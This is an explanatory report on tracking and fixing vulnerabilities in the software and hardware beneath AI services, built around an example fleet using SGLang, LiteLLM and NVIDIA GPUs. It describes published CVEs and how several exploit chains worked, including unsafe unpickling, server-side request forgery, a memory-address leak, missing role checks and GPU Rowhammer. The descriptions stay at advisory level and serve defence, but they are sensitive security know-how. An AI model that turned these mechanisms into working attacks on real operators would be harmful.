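# Tracking and fixing vulnerabilities in the software and hardware under AI services

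## The software and hardware under an AI service, and how a flaw in it becomes known

An AI service answers requests over a network with the output of a trained model. The model is a large file of numbers, and the operator runs it with a stack of fairly ordinary software on servers with graphics processors (GPUs). Any layer of that stack can contain a vulnerability, or flaw, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's data or take control of the machine. Vulnerability management is the routine work of knowing which components are in use, learning of flaws in them, and installing the fixes, or limiting the harm where no fix exists.

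The layers nearest the model are new, and flaws are often found in them. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 251 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 18 AI infrastructure projects since January 2024. The count covers only reusable AI software, so it excludes flaws in GPU drivers, firmware and chips.

### An example fleet

The running example is an invented company that uses real products. It owns 200 physical servers, called hosts. On 150 of them, data-centre GPUs run SGLang, an inference framework, which is a program that loads a trained model onto the GPUs and answers requests. Requests reach SGLang through LiteLLM, an LLM gateway, which is a proxy that routes requests to models and holds the API keys. Together they serve a public chat API. The company rents the other 50 hosts, which have NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation cards, to customers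 who run their own containers. A container is a packaged program that has its own files but shares the host's operating system kernel.

Users of the chat API send text, while customers on the rented hosts run whatever code they choose directly on the GPU, so a flaw that matters little on the chat hosts can be serious on the rented ones. A shared host is a machine where customers who do not trust each other run containers side by side.

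### One request, from the network to the chip

A question sent to the chat API reaches the gateway first. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway looks up the user's key in a cache, or in a PostgreSQL database if the cache has no entry. It then applies the rate limits, picks one of the running copies of the model and translates the request into the form that copy expects. The gateway is an ordinary program with no special operating system rights, but it holds the keys, teams and spending records of every customer, plus the credentials for the models behind it. It can also open connections on a user's behalf. If a request contains the web address of an image and the model's API does not accept addresses, LiteLLM downloads the image itself, up to 50 MB. Such features can let an attacker choose the address that a server fetches, a flaw that Dong and colleagues found in seven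 of their 18 projects.

The gateway sends the request to SGLang's web server, which is built on FastAPI, a Python web framework. *Life of a Request in SGLang*, a guide that quotes the project's source code, describes the next steps. The web server shares one process with the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered fragments that the model works on. A separate process, the scheduler, groups requests into batches and runs the model on the GPU. A detokenizer then turns the output back into text, which returns to the user through the web server and the gateway.

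SGLang has whatever rights the operator gave its container, which can be modest, but it necessarily has access to every user's prompts and to the model weights. Its web server's documented native endpoints include one that flushes the cache and one that replaces the model's weights. Someone who can reach this server without passing through the gateway may therefore be able to use management functions too.

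Inside the scheduler process, SGLang calls PyTorch, a library for running neural networks, and PyTorch calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which launch the computations on the GPU. These libraries run with the rights of the program that loads them. Those rights are enough to do damage, because some older model file formats can carry executable code. Across five projects, Dong and colleagues counted nine flaws in which software loaded a model file unsafely.

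The container runtime set up the container before the request arrived. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the low-level tool runC creates the container and, before starting it, calls a hook from the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The hook reads the container's configuration and makes the chosen GPUs available inside. It runs on the host, outside the container, and normally as root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. Part of this configuration can come from the container image. On the 50 rented hosts, customers supply the image, so a privileged program processes a stranger's input every time a container starts.

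The GPU driver sits below the container, and every program on the host uses the GPU through it. On Linux, it consists of several modules that run in the operating system kernel with full privileges. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the driver helps isolate programs by allocating GPU memory and writing the page tables, which determine which memory each program can reach. A CUDA program has the lowest privilege on the GPU and can access only the addresses that the driver has mapped for it. According to NVIDIA, the host needs the driver but not the CUDA Toolkit, because the container image can include its own copy. Updating the CUDA libraries therefore requires a new image, while updating the driver affects every container on the host.

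The GPU contains a small processor, the GPU System Processor, which initialises and manages the chip. It has the same level of privilege as the driver and runs firmware, which is software that runs on the device itself. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the firmware files ship with the driver. NVIDIA also requires all components of the driver stack to come from the same release, so updating the driver updates the firmware as well.

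GPU memory holds the model weights, the intermediate results for each conversation and the page tables themselves. The separation between programs depends on these contents staying correct. Lin and colleagues corrupted page tables on an RTX A6000 using Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. This gave an ordinary CUDA program access to all of the GPU's memory and, in a further step, root on the host. The attack assumed that the card's error correction was off. Two cloud providers they looked at rented out these cards with it off by default, and turning it on reduces speed by up to 10% and memory by 6%. The example company's rented hosts use the same card.

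Every server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely and that chat requests never touch. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) points out that the BMC runs independently of the operating system and keeps working when the server is shut down. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes the agencies' guidance that BMC firmware has access to all of the server's resources. By that measure it is the most privileged layer, and it is also the one security teams watch least. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reports that an intruder in the controller could remain after the operating system is reinstalled, and that monitoring tools on the host would detect little. It also warns that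 neither the infrastructure team nor the security team tends to take clear responsibility for the controller.

The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed attacks on a flaw in AMI's management firmware, which HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte and other makers build into their servers. The flaw has the maximum score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates severity from 0 to 10.

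### Who can fix what

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, distinguishes the vendor from the deployer in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The vendor prepares the patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and the deployer installs it. Who the deployer is depends on how the operator gets its computing power.

| Part | Own hardware | Rented GPU hosts | Model reached only through a provider's API |
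|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Operator | Operator | Operator, if it runs one |
| Inference framework, PyTorch, CUDA libraries | Operator | Operator | Provider |
| Container tools, GPU driver and its firmware | Operator | Operator if it rents whole machines; hosting company if it rents only containers | Provider |
| Management controller firmware | Operator | Hosting company | Provider |
| Defect in the chip or memory | No patch; operator can change settings or replace the card | No patch; mostly up to the hosting company | No patch; up to the provider |

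The example company appears in two columns. For its chat service, it owns and must update everything. For the 50 rented hosts, it is the hosting company, so it alone can update the driver beneath its customers' containers, but it cannot update the PyTorch inside them.

An operator with skilled staff could also repair some layers without waiting for the vendor. SGLang and LiteLLM are open source, and NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* says the company publishes the source of its Linux driver modules with every release. The firmware comes as binary files, so in practice NVIDIA has to repair it.

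Customers of a model API can fix only their own code, and they may not hear about flaws in the provider's systems. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) recommend publishing a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if someone other than the supplier has to act. A minor flaw that a provider quietly fixes on its own servers may meet neither condition.

### The life of a flaw

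A flaw usually enters a product long before anyone notices it. The operator is exposed from the day it installs the flawed version. Until someone notices the flaw, only general precautions help, such as keeping the management controllers off the public internet.

A well-intentioned person who finds the flaw reports it to the vendor, which checks the report and starts work on a fix. The two sides commonly agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything about the flaw, so that the vendor can finish the fix. The CVE Program does not set the embargo's length. During this period, a few more people know about the flaw, but the operator remains exposed and is usually not told. An attacker could also find the same flaw independently.

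The embargo ends with an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and, where there is one, the fix. The flaw also receives a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-24187, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The organisation that assigns the identifier is often the vendor. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, an organisation that discloses one of its identifiers should publish the matching record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. An operator who watches only the CVE list can therefore learn of a flaw up to three days after it becomes public, even when everyone follows the rules.

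A flaw can have a CVE identifier without having a patch. The CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix is available, and they recommend but do not require that the record name the fixed versions. After publication, an operator therefore may or may not have a fix to install.

A flaw can become public before a fix exists. Lin and colleagues reported their Rowhammer attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later published it with their code. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing security notice on Rowhammer. Operators of RTX A6000 cards have no patch to install and must rely on an interim control, a measure that lowers the risk without removing the flaw. Turning on error correction is an obvious candidate. Sometimes the lack of a fix is permanent. A record that covers only products that no longer receive fixes must carry the tag "unsupported-when-assigned",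 and the sensible response is to replace the product.

In the other situation, a fix exists but the operator has not installed it. The operator is responsible for this delay, which can be long on a GPU fleet because each host must be drained before its driver is replaced. Draining means sending the host no new work and letting the running work finish. If the example company updates ten of its 200 hosts a night, the update takes 20 nights, and until it is finished part of the fleet runs a driver with a publicly known flaw. An interim control is useful here too, but only until the fix is installed.

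Attacks can begin at any point, and publication tends to speed them up, since attackers can learn from an advisory where to look. One example is CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the step where LiteLLM checks a user's key. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* gives its CVSS score as 9.3. The project published an advisory on Monday 20 April 2026, but the GitHub Advisory Database, which feeds many automatic alerts, listed the flaw only on Friday 24 April, at 16:17 UTC. The security company Sysdig (2026) recorded the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours and 7 minutes later, early on Sunday. The requests targeted the database tables with the most valuable secrets. There may have been earlier attempts that Sysdig did not observe. Operators who followed the project's own page had more than five days to react before the recorded attempt, while those who waited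 for the database alert had a day and a half, most of it at the weekend.

An advisory for another product can also shorten the time, because AI projects often implement the same functions independently and make the same mistakes. Dong and colleagues built a system of AI agents that takes a published flaw and searches other projects for its equivalent. Starting from eight known flaws, and with a further case study, it found more than 20 new ones. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, so the full figure is less certain. Attackers can run the same kind of search. For the example company, a serious advisory about another inference framework is a reason to check whether SGLang has the same flaw, even though no CVE names SGLang yet.

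## Flaws in inference frameworks and gateways

AI projects repeat one another's mistakes partly because most of these mistakes are older than language models. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, looked at how far this is true. From the GitHub Advisory Database they took the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that matched keywords such as "llm", "vllm" or "langchain", which gave them 295. Advisories usually carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that classifies flaws by the underlying programming mistake. The 295 advisories had 99 different labels between them, and these ten occurred most often:

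| Weakness type | What goes wrong | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Outside input becomes part of a program | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | Loading saved data runs code hidden in it | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Outside input becomes part of a command | 22 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | The same, for commands to the operating system | 19 |
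| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Outside input becomes part of a web page | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file name leads outside the intended folder | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expression (CWE-1333) | A text search takes extremely long on certain input | 14 |
| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | A request can claim as much memory as it likes | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | A request can use up memory or computing time | 11 |
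| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Outside input becomes part of a database query | 11 |

Five of the ten are forms of injection, and together they occurred 95 times. Shifat and colleagues found no weakness type specific to language models. That was partly to be expected, because advisory writers pick labels from an existing catalogue and usually file a new kind of mistake under the nearest old one. Also, 35 of the 295 advisories in the sample concern packages that have little to do with language models.

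Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without relying on labels in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. Five security researchers examined 2,888 known flaws in 230 open-source AI components to work out what an attack on each would involve. Only 41 required the model itself to do something, such as write a command that the surrounding software then ran. The team left out doubtful cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher. These 41 flaws matter most to services that let a model use tools, and about half of them were critical. Filtering prompts does very little against the other flaws, but the ordinary methods of software security apply to them.

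Installing a fix is the most ordinary of those methods, but about a fifth of the entries had no fix yet when Shifat and colleagues gathered their data.

### Loading data that contains code

Pickle is a format Python programs use to save and exchange objects. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions, so a program that loads a pickle from an untrusted source may run an attacker's code. PyTorch's older model files are pickles, which is one reason many projects have moved to safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a description of them.

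Changing the model format does not remove pickles from the rest of the system. The inference framework vLLM can divide its work between several hosts, which send each other data. In CVE-2025-47277, a host unpickled data that arrived over a network connection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source software, three parties reported the problem independently. The fix makes vLLM accept these connections only on the private network interface the operator has configured, so it helps only if strangers cannot reach that network.

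In CVE-2025-30165, the secondary hosts of a vLLM cluster unpickled data sent by the primary host. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) warns that an attacker who had taken over the primary host could use this to take over the secondary hosts. An attacker who could redirect traffic on the internal network might not need to compromise the primary host. An operator who finds one compromised machine in such a cluster should therefore suspect all of them.

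Downloading a model can also bring in code. vLLM's `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether code from a model's repository may run, but in CVE-2025-66448, loading a model's configuration could bypass it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes an attack that uses two repositories, in which the victim only has to load the model from the first. Besides servers, the flaw exposed test systems and developers' machines that used vLLM's loading functions. SGLang, the example company's framework, also has a flaw involving malicious model files, CVE-2026-5760. The company can reduce this kind of risk by keeping approved copies of its models in its own storage and blocking its GPU hosts from downloading from public repositories.

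### Fetching an address that the attacker chose

LiteLLM downloads images from addresses that users supply. If a user can choose any address, the server may connect to systems closed to the public and may send its own credentials with the request. This is usually called server-side request forgery.

Ma and colleagues cite LiteLLM's CVE-2024-6587 as an example of an ordinary request parameter controlling where the server connects. A caller could replace the model provider's address with another, and LiteLLM would send its request there, along with the operator's OpenAI key. An attacker could then use the key from anywhere until the operator revoked it.

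A list of permitted destinations is the natural fix. The example company's gateway only needs to send prompts to the company's own SGLang servers, so its list is short. Image downloads are harder to restrict, because users may keep their images anywhere. The gateway can at least refuse addresses inside the company's network, and it has to repeat that check after every redirect. If the company's model handles only text, the company can turn image downloads off.

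### Memory errors in media and model files

Programs that read complicated file formats have to trust or check many numbers in the file, such as an image's width or the length of a data block. Much of this software is written in languages that do not stop it from reading or writing past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. Writing past the end can let an attacker take over the program, and reading past it can reveal somebody else's data.

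CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM combines a memory-overwrite bug with an information leak. The bug is in a widely used video library that vLLM depends on, and is tracked separately as CVE-2025-9951. When a user sent vLLM a video URL, the server automatically downloaded and decoded the video, and a malicious file could make the decoder overwrite memory. An attacker would normally struggle to do more than crash the server this way, because the operating system places programs at random locations in memory. But when vLLM failed to open an image, it returned the full error message, which contained a memory address. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778*, this leak reduced the number of locations an attacker had to try from four billion to about eight.

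The flaw let a stranger run commands on a vLLM server, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives it a CVSS score of 9.8. It affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Setting an API key was not a reliable defence, because the attack works before authentication on one route, according to the project's advisory, which GitLab republishes in its advisory database. Red Hat found no interim control that met its standards for ease of use and stability. However, the project's advisory lists servers that do not serve a video model as unaffected, so an operator who could not update at once could have taken the video models out of service and kept the text models running.

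CVE-2026-7482 let attackers read memory from Ollama, a framework that people often use to run models on their own machines. Users can upload a model file, which Ollama converts into a more compact form. The file states the size of each block of numbers, but Ollama did not compare that size with the amount of data actually present. If the stated size was too large, Ollama read into neighbouring memory and copied what it found into the converted model. An attacker could then have Ollama upload that model to a server of the attacker's choosing. Neither the conversion function nor the upload function required a login. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations among the data that could leak. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.1, and version 0.17.1 fixes it.

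The Hacker News reports that the flaw probably affects more than 300,000 servers. Cyera, the company that found it, reports in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that about 300,000 servers are exposed on the public internet. Cyera's figure counts reachable servers, some of which may already have been running the fixed version, which had been available for more than two months.

The sources also disagree about why so many Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Cyera describes Ollama as open to every network by default, while OSV and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* describe it as accepting connections only from the same machine by default. OSV adds that operators widely use a documented setting to open it to other machines. Either way, operators need to check the setting on each machine. Cyera advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to assume that secrets in its memory have leaked,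 and to replace them.

The Ollama fix was also easy to overlook. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, a timeline by a company that sells protection against such attacks, Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026 and the fixed version came out on 25 February. The release notes did not describe it as a security fix. Cyera asked MITRE, which runs the CVE list, for an identifier on 2 March and got no answer. Another organisation, Echo, assigned one on 28 April and published the record on 1 May. The fix was therefore available for just over two months before operators had an alert about it, though those who updated Ollama routinely were already protected.

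In August 2025, the security company Wiz published a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). As in vLLM, the attack began with an error message that leaked information. A very large request could make Triton's Python component return the name of a private area of shared memory, which processes use to exchange data quickly. Triton also let clients specify an area of shared memory for their own input and output, without checking that it belonged to them. An attacker who knew the private name could therefore read and alter the component's internal data, then take control of the server, all without logging in. NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in release 25.07. An operator who assessed the flaws separately might have delayed fixing the leak because it seemed minor, although the rest of the attack depended on it.

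### Requests with no upper limit

Inference servers already use most of their memory, so a request that makes them allocate much more can crash them. The crash ends every request running on that server, and the server must reload the model before it can answer new ones.

vLLM's handling of video frames is a typical case. By default, vLLM takes at most 32 frames from a video. A user can also send a video as a series of still images inside the request itself, and the code for that path did not apply the limit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026) explains that a single request with thousands of images could exhaust the server's memory. Someone had written the right check but had put it on only one of two paths to the same function.

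This flaw has two CVE identifiers. OSV's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) describes the same function and links to the same code change, but it appeared about ten weeks after the other record, and the details differ:

| | CVE-2026-34755 | CVE-2026-5497 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 April 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| First affected version | 0.7.0 | 0.8.0 |
| Fixed version | 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 |
| Login needed, according to the score | Yes, an ordinary account | No |
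| CVSS score | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Weakness type | Allocation without limits | Uncontrolled resource consumption |

The 3 April record refers to vLLM's own advisory, so its version range is the safer one to use. Someone running a 0.7 release who looked up only CVE-2026-5497 would wrongly conclude that the server was safe. The login entries differ partly because vLLM can run with or without an API key. The same mistake also has a different CWE label in each record. Both labels are in Shifat and colleagues' top ten, so the exact ranking within that list means little, although the broad picture probably holds.

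Until an operator can update, limiting request size at the gateway reduces the danger but does not remove it, because very small images take up far more space once the server decodes them.

### Missing checks on who is asking

After authentication confirms that a caller has a valid login, authorisation checks whether that caller may perform the requested action. Programmers forget the second check more easily, because a function without it still works correctly in every test that an administrator runs.

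Ollama's conversion and upload functions had no authentication. LiteLLM, the gateway in the example fleet, has had several authorisation flaws. In one, any logged-in user could change the gateway's configuration without being an administrator. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597*, this let them run their own code on the gateway, read files from the server or take over a more powerful account. Version 1.83.0 fixes the flaw. No configuration setting protected older versions, and the only advice for operators who could not update was to limit who received keys.

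Another LiteLLM function lets users edit their own accounts. It correctly stopped them from editing other accounts but did not limit which fields they could change, so users could change their own role. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2600* explains that a user who could reach this function could become an administrator of the whole gateway, with access to all keys and prompt history. People who administer one organisation's accounts on a shared gateway had legitimate access to the function. Version 1.83.10 fixed the flaw.

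### LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers repeatedly targeted LiteLLM in 2026. In March, outsiders published malicious versions of the package. In late April, attackers tried to exploit CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's key check. Sysdig saw an attempt a day and a half after the GitHub alert. The flaw allowed SQL injection because LiteLLM inserted a caller's key into a database query, so text posing as a key could change what the query did. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the flaw let attackers read and possibly alter the database, and that CISA had added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue by 11 May.

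CVE-2026-42271, which also became public in April, is a flaw in the function that LiteLLM administrators use to test connections to outside tools before saving them. LiteLLM connects models to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some of the tools are programs that it starts itself. The test function accepted a complete configuration, including the command that starts the tool, and ran that command with the gateway's own rights. It checked that the caller had a valid key but did not check the caller's role. GitLab lists versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 as affected, with a score of 9.9. From 1.83.7 on, only administrators can use the function.

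The need for a valid key might protect a service used inside a company where only a few colleagues have keys, but it offers little protection on a public chat API like the example company's, where every customer has one.

A flaw in Starlette, the Python web framework that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, then removed even that requirement. Each request includes a path, which Starlette uses to choose the function to run, and a Host header, which names the server. Starlette also combined the two into a full address without checking that the header was valid. As OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* explains, a malformed header could make the path in that address differ from the one the caller had requested. A security check that used the address could then approve a request for something harmless while Starlette ran a protected function.

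Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could combine CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, to run commands on a LiteLLM server without a key. Starlette 1.0.1 fixes CVE-2026-48710, and LiteLLM 1.83.7 includes an updated version of Starlette.

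The *Security Advisory* from X41 D-Sec, the company credited with finding the flaw, points out that FastAPI is also built on Starlette. SGLang's web server uses FastAPI, so the example company has to look for old copies of Starlette on its 150 chat hosts as well as on the gateway. An old copy does not prove that SGLang is open to attack, because the flaw only matters where an access check relies on the assembled address. Updating Starlette is probably less work than finding out whether SGLang has such a check.

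CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to the KEV catalogue on 8 June 2026 and gave US federal civilian agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security had no details of the attacks, and nobody had confirmed that the attackers were also using the Starlette flaw. Operators who could not update were to block the two test functions, restrict network access to the gateway and replace the credentials it stored.

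Some operators had LiteLLM because it came with another product. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* lists LiteLLM as part of Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI. The fix for OpenShift AI 3.4 is dated 22 June, the day of CISA's deadline, so customers who relied on that product's updates had to install it that day to meet the deadline.

CVE-2026-59822, an authentication flaw in another part of LiteLLM's MCP support, followed in July. When a caller's key failed the check, LiteLLM could fall back to a different login method, which replaced the failed result with an empty user record. The request then continued as though the caller had logged in. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* explains that a caller with an invented credential could list the connected tools, use them and reach the services behind them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates publication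 to 8 July and scores the flaw 8.8 under CVSS version 4 and 8.2 under version 3. LiteLLM 1.84.0 contains the fix. Blocking the MCP routes at a proxy in front of the gateway protects older versions.

Eight weeks later, on 2 September, CISA added CVE-2026-59822 to the KEV catalogue. It added the Starlette flaw the same day, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, so attackers had already used that flaw, though not necessarily against LiteLLM.

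Taken together, the fixes look like this:

| LiteLLM version with the fix | Mistake | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83.0 | No role check on the configuration function | Any login | Own code on the gateway, files, other accounts |
| 1.83.7 | No role check on the tool test (CVE-2026-42271) | Any valid key, or none together with the Starlette flaw | Commands on the host |
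| 1.83.10 | Users could change their own role | Access to the account function | Full administration |
| 1.84.0 | Failed key check did not stop the request (CVE-2026-59822) | Nothing | Connected tools and their services |

A company that installed 1.83.7 in time for the June deadline had fixed the flaw on CISA's list but still had the two in the bottom rows. The deadline covered only that flaw, so the sensible target was the newest version the company could test. Attackers were still looking for old versions in autumn. Decoy servers run by the Shadowserver Foundation, whose data appears in the public vulnerability database GCVE, were still recording attempts against CVE-2026-42271 on 7 November, although the daily average over the previous 30 days was less than half the 90-day average.

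### Why an update is not enough after an attack

A gateway stores its users' keys and the credentials for the models behind it, and often also credentials for connected tools and its own database. An attacker who can run commands on the gateway can usually read all of these. Help Net Security quotes Horizon3.ai's warning that the attacker could also move into connected systems.

Installing the fixed version stops further theft but does not disable keys that an attacker has already copied. A stolen provider key works from any computer, so the attacker no longer needs the gateway, and the operator may first notice the theft on a bill. Replacing a key means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. Keeping the old key valid while customers switch also gives the attacker more time to use it.

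The example company should update LiteLLM, or at least cut the gateway off from the internet, before replacing its keys, because an attacker could otherwise steal the new ones in the same way. It should also look for administrator accounts that nobody remembers creating, because an attacker who could alter the database may have added one. If the flaw let an attacker run commands on the host, rebuilding the gateway from a clean image is safer than updating it in place, since the attacker may have left a program behind.

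If strangers could reach a gateway with one of these flaws while attacks were under way, the company should replace its customers' keys without waiting for proof that someone stole them. Companies will be tempted to wait, because each customer has to put a new key into their own software, and some will take weeks. But proof may never come, because the Ollama attack leaves no error in the logs, according to Indusface, and an attacker who can run commands on a gateway may be able to delete its logs.

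## Flaws in GPU drivers, container tools and firmware

On the chat service, an attacker needs a flaw in the gateway or in SGLang before they can run their own programs. Customers of the 50 rented hosts can run their own programs from the start. Only the GPU software, the container tools and the Linux kernel separate these customers from each other, and a single flaw in any of them can remove that separation.

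### The parts of the GPU software

NVIDIA's driver runs partly in the operating system kernel and partly inside ordinary programs. A program in a container sends requests to the driver's kernel modules through a device file that represents the GPU, for example to reserve memory or start a computation. The modules carry out these requests with full privileges, so they must check each one as if it came from an attacker. One module, UVM, manages memory shared by the processor and the GPU. *CVE-2026-24195 (GCVE-0-2026-24195)* (2026), a record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a flaw in UVM's checks on user input that could lead to a denial of service.

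The GPU software that runs inside ordinary programs consists of libraries. Some belong to the driver and must match the version of the kernel modules, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the host's copies available in every container. Others come with the container image. A flaw in a library normally gives an attacker only the rights of the program that loaded it, but it can still be severe if the library processes untrusted files. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) reports a memory error with a score of 9.8, CVE-2026-65135, in NVIDIA's Video Codec SDK for Linux, which programs use to process video on the GPU. That bulletin covered NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX embedded computers, not data-centre servers.

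Operators who rent out virtual machines instead of containers may use NVIDIA's vGPU software. Its Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host and divides a card among several virtual machines, each with its own guest driver. Customers don't share a kernel, as they would with containers, but they all depend on the manager. NVIDIA fixed flaws in the manager in October 2025 and January 2026 that a malicious virtual machine could trigger, according to an index of its bulletins (*Security Bulletin* (2025) and *Security Bulletin* (2026)).

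Some NVIDIA cards also support Multi-Instance GPU, which splits the card in hardware, but the driver still sets up the partitions. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes an insecure default that could corrupt data or hang the GPU while an operator changes the partitions. The RTX A6000 cards in the rented hosts do not support Multi-Instance GPU.

| Part | Where it runs | What a flaw can expose | What the operator updates |
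|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Host kernel | The host and every customer on it | Driver |
| Driver's own libraries | Inside each program | That program | Driver |
| CUDA and other libraries in the image | Inside each program | That program | Container image |
| GPU firmware | The GPU | All work on that GPU, possibly the host | Driver |
| Virtual GPU Manager | Host, beneath the virtual machines | The host and other virtual machines | vGPU software |
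| Container Toolkit | Host, usually as root, when a container starts | The host and every customer on it | Toolkit package |

### What "local" means on a shared host

CVSS scores include an attack vector, which records how close an attacker has to be. "Network" means the attacker can work from another machine. "Local" usually means the attacker must already be able to run a program on the affected machine. This requirement is a real obstacle on a personal computer, but every customer on a rented host already meets it.

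All containers on a host share the same kernel and GPU driver. The kernel separates them by giving each one its own view of files, processes and network connections. An attacker who gains control of the kernel through the driver can bypass this separation, read other customers' data and take over the host.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* describes the most serious flaw in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin, a use-after-free in the Linux driver. The driver keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back. If an attacker manages to place their own data there in the meantime, the driver works with that data. MITRE lists code execution, privilege escalation and information disclosure among the possible effects.

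NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1, which for a local flaw means that NVIDIA considered it able to cross a security boundary. CVSS adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for the damage. The first is at most 2.52 for a local attack, and the second is 5.87 for complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the total is at most 8.4 after rounding up. A local flaw can score higher only if its "scope" is changed, meaning that the damage reaches beyond the component responsible for the flaw.

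Others rated the May flaws very differently. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) gives them all its lowest severity, while listing code execution as the worst effect and local access as the means of attack. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing to researchers, rated the same driver flaws "high" and told its members that the Linux driver appeared to matter most to them among the NVIDIA products with new fixes. The example company should use OSG's rating for its rented hosts, though the low rating may suit a personal computer.

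The company's chat hosts run only its own containers, so an attacker would mainly use a driver flaw there after breaking into a container. An attacker who takes over SGLang through a flaw like those in the previous section can run programs in its container, and from there try to exploit any local driver flaw. The driver update on the chat hosts can therefore wait a little longer, provided that SGLang is up to date.

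In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, on NVIDIA's forum, an operator asked whether a financial company had to install the May fix on servers with no outside connection, since the flaw was local. The operator had no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell, which made the servers, had referred the question to NVIDIA. A closed network protects against attackers on the internet but not against people and programs inside it, so the flaw still matters if several teams share the servers or staff bring in container images from outside.

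### NVIDIA's driver bulletins in 2026

NVIDIA publishes driver flaws in batches. Three of its 2026 bulletins look like this:

| Bulletin | Flaws | Highest score | Worst flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 7.8 | Several with the same score |
| May | 14 or 15 | 8.8 | CVE-2026-24187, Linux driver |
| 30 September | 114 | 9.9 | CVE-2026-47574, Virtual GPU Manager on Linux |

Counts from secondary sources can be unreliable. The index of NVIDIA's bulletins shows only two flaws for January, one in an audio driver for Windows and one in the Virtual GPU Manager. A machine-readable advisory in the GCVE database lists others, including CVE-2025-33217 and CVE-2025-33218.

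TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 NVIDIA GPU driver flaws for May, while Cybersecurity Help counts 15. The Japanese site ASCII.jp names 13 "main" flaws, eight rated high and five medium. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a third-party copy of NVIDIA's notice, links to two more, CVE-2026-24200 and CVE-2026-24201, so the total is probably 15. The difference would not change what anyone has to install.

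The two reports' September figures are consistent. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) lists 98 flaws in the display driver, 63 high-severity and 35 medium, in components including the kernel-mode layer and the firmware. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) breaks down all 114 flaws as one critical, 76 high and 37 medium. The other 16, in the vGPU software, must therefore be one critical, 13 high and two medium.

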